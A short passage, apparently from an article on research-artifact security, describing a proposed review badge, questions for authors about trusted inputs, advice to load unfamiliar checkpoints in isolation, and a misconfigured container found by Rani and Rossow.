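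They propose an optional badge for artifacts that have gone through such a check, and a short list of questions for authors, such as whether the code accepts input from outsiders and whether the instructions explain which inputs it trusts. The badge would show that someone had looked for problems, but it wouldn't guarantee that the code was safe. A team should still load an unfamiliar checkpoint only on an isolated machine. A container helps only if its owner sets it up carefully. Rani and Rossow found one, used for visiting unknown websites, that ran with full administrator rights and could write to the host computer's files.
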